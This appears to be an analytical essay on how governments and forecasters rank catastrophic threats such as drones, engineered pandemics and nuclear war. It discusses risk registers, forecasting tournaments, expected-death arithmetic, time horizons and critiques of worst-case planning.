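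The IAEA does not blame either side for incidents in the war in Ukraine. Grossi said the agency could report only what it had verified independently. Not assigning blame helps it keep inspectors on both sides of the front, but it leaves governments to decide whom to punish. The critic thought uncertainty about who attacked might prevent hasty retaliation. It might also lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country, and nothing about Barakah shows which is more likely.

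Fighting around nuclear sites can also make it harder to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On 7 June 2026 a drone badly damaged a building at a storage site for used reactor fuel near Chornobyl. The building contained an office for IAEA inspectors. Casks of used fuel stood a few hundred metres away, but radiation levels stayed normal.

The much larger problem is in Iran, where in June 2026 inspectors still could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium they had lost track of a year earlier. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. War had stopped all inspections in February, and by June they had resumed only at the Bushehr power plant. Aircraft and missiles did most of the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, so drones are only a small part of the reason inspectors cannot account for the uranium.

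## How do analysts rank these threats, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

In official assessments and expert forecasts, analysts usually treat pandemics and nuclear war as the gravest of these dangers, but they rarely ask about drones directly. They disagree about whether an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war is the greater threat. The order depends on how far ahead they look, how many deaths an event must cause before they count it, and how much weight they give to people not yet born. The rankings are a reasonable guide to which threats could kill very large numbers of people, but a poor guide to how likely the rarest events are.

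### Government assessments

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the latest public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version they consider plausible, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They look two years ahead for malicious risks, which can change quickly, and five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards.

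The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, which the register groups together, among the country's most significant risks. The first three rows of the table give the scores for these attacks in the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025), and the last row gives the 2026 score for a pandemic.

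| Risk | Impact | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CBRN attack | 5 (catastrophic) | 1–5% | 2 years |
| Medium CBRN attack | 3 (moderate) | 5–25% | 2 years |
| Smaller CBRN attack | 2 (limited) | 5–25% | 2 years |
| Pandemic | 5 (catastrophic) | 5–25% | 5 years |

Each CBRN score in the register is an average across several scenarios. Officials do not publish a separate score for each scenario, so readers cannot use the register to compare a biological attack with a nuclear one. The top band for deaths on the impact scale starts just above 1,000, so an attack that killed 2,000 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 10 million.

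The different periods can also mislead. A medium CBRN attack and a pandemic both have a 5 to 25 percent chance over their respective periods. If the risks are constant, that is about 2.5 to 13 percent a year for the attack but 1 to 6 percent for the pandemic.

Malicious drone use entered the UK's public risk register in 2023, as the IET's *Severed internet cables and malicious drones enter national list of risks* reported. The Cabinet Office's entry, *Malicious drone incident*, had a score for likelihood and impact. Its scenario, quoted by the trade site Unmanned Airspace, was disruption at an airport, so the score does not show how officials rate a drone attack meant to kill thousands. A smaller attack might come under "terrorist attacks in publicly accessible locations", which the 2025 edition gave a moderate impact and a likelihood above 25 percent. That edition kept the drone entry, in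 its chapter on accidents and systems failures, but removed the score, and its list of changes gives no reason. The guide to the 2026 edition does not mention drones.

American intelligence agencies publish a yearly assessment that describes likelihood mostly in words. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) mainly covers the following year. The agencies begin with organised crime, drugs and migration, and report that fentanyl and similar drugs killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025. They also list weapons of mass destruction among their top concerns for the US homeland, and judge that nuclear proliferation and chemical and biological warfare capabilities continue to grow.

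The American assessment has no chapter on drones. The agencies discuss them mainly as military weapons, for example as cheap systems that a state could launch alongside advanced missiles to strain American defences. They think the most likely terrorist attacker in the United States is a lone offender already living there. A one-year outlook gives more prominence to threats that are already causing harm than to a technology that might take five years to become dangerous, although the agencies say they include some threats because early work could prevent worse ones.

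Surveys of professionals have similar gaps. The World Economic Forum's 2025–2026 survey had a single item for "biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards". Drones would have to fall under a broader item, such as "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies". One question asked respondents to choose the risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Someone who thought a pandemic weapon was the worst danger of the century, but very unlikely to appear that year, would have had to choose something else.

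Professionals can also become less concerned about a threat while its official risk rating stays high. According to the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), only 3.4 percent of the resilience practitioners surveyed named a pandemic or other non-occupational disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, but the British government rates a pandemic as one of the most severe risks the country faces.

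### Forecasts of global catastrophe

Longer-term studies cover much larger disasters. In 2022 the US Congress ordered a government assessment of global catastrophic risk, and RAND published the resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024. It deals mainly with the next decade and assesses six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Drones are not among them. RAND treats AI partly as something that could make the other hazards worse.

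In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord considers only existential catastrophes in the next century, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential. He puts the chance of one from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, and gives no separate estimate for drones. He warns that these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the pandemic figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, engineered pandemics would still be the greater risk, at about 1 in 90 compared with about 1 in 330 for nuclear war. Critics, including the philosopher David Thorstad, think the danger from pandemics is much smaller.

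In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated such risks and tried to persuade one another. They considered two possible outcomes by 2100, a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity within five years and an extinction that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the median estimates, and the last column gives those of specialists in each subject.

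| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Specialists thought nuclear weapons were more likely than engineered pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity, but that engineered pathogens were more likely to kill almost everyone. Their median estimates imply that if an engineered pathogen killed a tenth of humanity, the chance of extinction would be roughly one in three. The superforecasters' medians imply a chance of about 1 in 80, and the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first for both outcomes. The two groups therefore disagreed about how disasters unfold as well as how often they happen, and months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement.

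The institute has since asked about smaller disasters. In a nuclear survey published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. In a 2025 survey on biology, the median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

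| Assessment | Looks ahead | Size of event | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, 2025 | 2 or 5 years | Any national emergency | Included, but not scored |
| US intelligence agencies, 2026 | Mainly 1 year | No fixed minimum | Mainly as military weapons |
| RAND, 2024 | About 10 years | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide | Not one of the six hazards |
| Ord, 2020 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | No separate estimate |
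| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | To 2100 | At least 10% of humanity, or extinction | Not a separate cause |
| Nuclear survey, 2024 | To 2045 | More than 10 million deaths | Not a separate cause |
| Biological survey, 2025 | 1 year | More than 100,000 deaths | Outside its subject |

The long-term studies reasonably leave drones out, because even a very large drone attack on a city would probably fall far below their thresholds. But this omission is not evidence about the chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people, which is too small for the long-term studies and too unusual for most of the short-term ones. Forecasters may also count some of the danger from drones under another heading. For example, they would record a nuclear war started by a drone attack as a nuclear catastrophe. Ord calls anything that makes other catastrophes more likely a "risk factor", and his main example is war between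 great powers.

### Expected deaths

The table below uses invented figures to compare a frequent small threat with a rare large one by expected deaths. The last two columns show the scores each threat would get under the UK register's two-year period for malicious risks and its bands for deaths.

| Invented threat | Yearly chance | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Likelihood score | Score for deaths |
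|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| B, if less likely | 0.0005% | 10 million | 50 | 1 | 5 |

Threat A is 500 times likelier than threat B, but B's expected toll is 20 times greater. The two risks would be equal if B's yearly chance were actually 0.0005 percent.

We can't tell from the historical record which figure for B is right, because the chance of seeing no such event in 80 years is 99.2 percent at the higher figure and 99.96 percent at the lower one. Analysts have to rely on other evidence, such as how many people could make the weapon and how many would want to.

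The register gives the lowest likelihood score to anything below 0.2 percent, so it cannot distinguish the two versions of B either. A planner who looked only at the scores would probably put A first. B might not appear in the register at all, because officials discard highly unlikely versions of each risk before scoring it. Discarding them is sensible for deciding how many ambulances a region needs, but it means the register was not designed to find threats like B.

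The same calculation with the real forecasts cannot show whether epidemics or drones have the higher expected death toll. The survey asked about epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, but it does not estimate how many the average one would kill, which matters most in the comparison. A 0.3 percent yearly chance of an epidemic that killed exactly 100,000 people would mean 300 expected deaths a year, fewer than the 1,376 civilians whom drones are known to have killed in Ukraine in 2025. If the average epidemic of this kind killed more than about 460,000 people, the expected yearly toll would be higher than the drones'. If it killed 10 million, the expected toll would be 30,000 a year.

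Averaging forecasts creates another problem. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 0.001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. The median is 0.01 percent, but the mean is about 0.22 percent, or 22 times as high. Someone who trusts the five equally should use the mean to calculate expected deaths, but nearly all of that mean comes from one forecaster, who may be wrong. Forecasting studies often report medians because one extreme answer affects them much less, but a median can make a rare disaster look less important than the group's views as a whole justify.

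Ranking threats by expected deaths also treats 1,000 disasters that each kill 1,000 people as equal to one that kills a million. Some safety rules give extra weight to the larger disaster. Dutch guidance for hazardous industrial sites accepts an accident that kills 100 people only if it is 100 times rarer than one that kills 10, although being 10 times rarer would be enough to keep expected deaths equal. By that standard, B would be 200,000 times as serious as A. One reason for such a rule is that a very large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and bring down a government, but the rule also makes the ranking depend even more on the least certain numbers.

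### Time horizon

A longer time horizon makes rare events look more important, even if their expected deaths per year stay the same. Over one year, A is 500 times as likely as B to happen at least once. Over a century, A is almost certain and B has about a 1 percent chance, so A is only about 100 times as likely.

The ranking can reverse as risks change. Suppose A stays at 50 expected deaths a year, while a third invented threat, C, starts at 10 and doubles every two years as the technology spreads.

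| Years counted | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 24 |
| 5 | 250 | 112 |
| 10 | 500 | 748 |

With the same data, an agency looking one or two years ahead would rank A first, while one looking ten years ahead would rank C first. This is one reason an intelligence assessment and a book about the next century can disagree without either being wrong. However, the ten-year result depends on the doubling continuing, and small errors in a growth rate compound over time. Drones might also be the growing threat, because the share of casualties they cause in Ukraine has risen sharply since 2022, while nobody has measured such a fast change in biological weapons.

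### Thresholds and future generations

When analysts raise the minimum death toll for an event to be counted, drones drop off the list first. If they count only events that kill at least 10,000 people, threat A drops off, although it kills 50 people a year on average. If they count only events that kill a tenth of humanity, threat B drops off too. The threshold can also change the order of the remaining threats, as it did for the specialists in the 2022 tournament.

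A threshold, such as the death of 10 percent of humanity, is useful because it makes a question precise enough to answer. But choosing one means deciding which deaths count, and there is no technical reason to prefer 10 percent to 1 percent. A health ministry and a philosopher who studies extinction may need different thresholds.

Ord considers extinction much worse than a disaster that kills most people but lets the survivors recover, because extinction also prevents all future generations from living. Another invented comparison shows how much this can matter. One threat has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of killing 10 million people, or 50,000 expected deaths a year. The other has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, or 8,000 expected deaths a year. Counting only people alive today, the first threat is about six times as serious.

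Suppose that extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives. If each counts as much as a present life, the expected loss from the second threat is 108,000 lives a year, which makes it the more serious one. The two threats are equally serious if a future life counts for 42 percent of a present one. Someone who expects trillions of future people would rank the threats equally even if they gave each of those people very little weight.

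Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad, in itself, that possible people never come to exist. Someone who thinks it isn't bad can still see extinction as terrible, because it would kill everyone now alive, but has less reason to rank an unlikely extinction above a much more likely disaster. More evidence about weapons would not resolve this disagreement. Among the threats compared here, giving future generations a lot of weight mostly favours work on engineered pathogens, and to a lesser extent on nuclear war. It would favour work on drones only if drones made an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or another threat to humanity's survival more likely.

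### How accurate have forecasters been?

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100, but some of the same people's short-term forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The institute later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on short-term questions, and that the more accurate forecasters did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Short-term results therefore do little to help us choose between the groups' estimates of catastrophe.

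Forecasters made the opposite error about biology, overestimating how much AI would help the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial. It would therefore be a mistake to correct all their forecasts in the same direction.

Official scores also move for reasons other than a change in the danger. In 2026 the UK government raised its impact rating for a water supply failure to "catastrophic" because further analysis found much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected. The 2025 edition raised the likelihood rating for disruption to oil trade routes by one step, on a scale where each step is about a fivefold change. A one-step difference between two threats is therefore weak evidence that one is more dangerous.

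The register's most important success was with pandemics, which it had rated among the most serious risks long before COVID-19 arrived. But the planning scenario assumed an illness like influenza, and the minister responsible for the 2025 edition wrote that the country "was not as prepared as it should have been".

### The criticism of worst-case planning

Some specialists think frightening scenarios make governments worse at dealing with real threats. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that speculation about AI-enabled biological weapons now dominates public discussion, while policymakers neglect what states are already doing. Russia is using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine, and China's military is rethinking biological warfare. They warn that the United States could again be unprepared for an actual attack.

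Arnold and Mauroni describe a cycle that began after the Cold War. During the Cold War, they write, technical advisers with experience of weapons of mass destruction guided policy. After 2001, people from other fields gained influence with untested scenarios about terrorists. When the invasion of Iraq found no such weapons, policymakers lost interest in the subject, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran continued to develop or use them. Each new attack then surprised leaders, who improvised a response and appointed a commission.

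The United States has also lost many of the institutions that connected specialists with policymakers. Congress ended an annual report on countering proliferation in 2013, and the Defense Department closed an advisory committee on reducing such threats in 2019. A conference series that brought technical and policy staff together ended after 2023. Arnold and Mauroni do not expect the current administration to restore the lost offices. They propose clearer arrangements for working with companies and researchers, and more regular use of data on current trends.

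Their account of lost expertise is persuasive, but it does not show that attention to nightmare scenarios caused the loss. Several of the cuts came before the recent warnings about AI, and by their own description, speculation filled a gap the cuts had left. If that is right, a government could rebuild its expertise without ignoring future threats, and the expertise would probably help it judge those threats better.

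Arnold and Mauroni write about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If their preference for current trends were applied more widely, it would support paying more attention to drones, which kill people every day, than to AI-designed pathogens, which have killed nobody. It would not support treating drones as weapons of mass destruction, because that is itself a worst-case scenario.

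Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI* that officials in the 1990s worried about so many new technological threats, including cyberattacks and biological terrorism, that they did not know which to concentrate on. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 then used ordinary airliners. By contrast, the official commission blamed a "failure of imagination", and several American commentators used the 25th anniversary of the attacks to warn of a similar failure over AI.

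As an intern at a non-proliferation research centre in 1999, Lawson wrote reports on Aum Shinrikyo for a database of chemical and biological incidents. He points out that experts kept warning about biological terrorism after the cult's biological attacks had failed.

The history is less one-sided than Lawson suggests. The CIA had a unit tracking Osama bin Laden from 1996, so officials had not overlooked al-Qaeda, and the commission also blamed agencies for failing to share what they knew. Fears of exotic attacks may have distracted officials, but it is hard to show that the hijackings would have failed without them. One of those fears also came true a week after the hijackings, when someone posted the first anthrax letters. The letters killed far fewer people than the hijackings, so the episode partly supports both sides.

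### The case against waiting

The main reply to these critics is that a record of past attacks comes too late if the first one could kill millions, and that no such record could ever exist for extinction. Philip Bobbitt, a former director of strategic planning at the US National Security Council whom Lawson criticises, wrote in September 2026 that small groups or even individuals might use AI to make a deadly, contagious pathogen, and that the US was again failing to prevent a predictable attack. Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Congress that AI was advancing faster than institutions were adapting, and that private companies held the most important information.

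People make the same argument about drones. In June, when the United States was protecting World Cup matches from possible drone attacks, the Atlantic Council's *Don't wait for a disaster to develop strong US counter-drone capabilities* (2026) called for wider efforts. In September, *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that analysts believed the jihadist movement had become too divided to repeat an operation as sophisticated as the 2001 attacks, but that advanced technologies now posed equally dangerous terrorist threats.

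For the same anniversary, Ruberry's headline paired AI with drones, while Bobbitt named cyberattacks and pathogens. The argument against waiting applies equally to all of these threats, and to many that will never materialise, so it doesn't help a government decide which to put first. Lawson's criticism is strongest here, because a government that prepares for every imaginable disaster may not prepare properly for any of them.

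Governments can raise or lower a threat's priority before any attack occurs, using evidence such as laboratory trials, foiled plots or a working demonstration of a new weapon. The forecasters who lowered their estimate of biological risk after the Active Site trial did this on a small scale. The method works best for threats that develop in stages outsiders can see, and less well for secret state programmes, where a lack of evidence may mean only that the programme is well hidden.

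The UK government also plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity. A hospital with spare capacity can treat victims of a drone attack, an epidemic or a train crash, so officials don't need to know which will come first. But general preparation has limits, because a health service that could cope with 1,000 casualties might collapse under 10 million.
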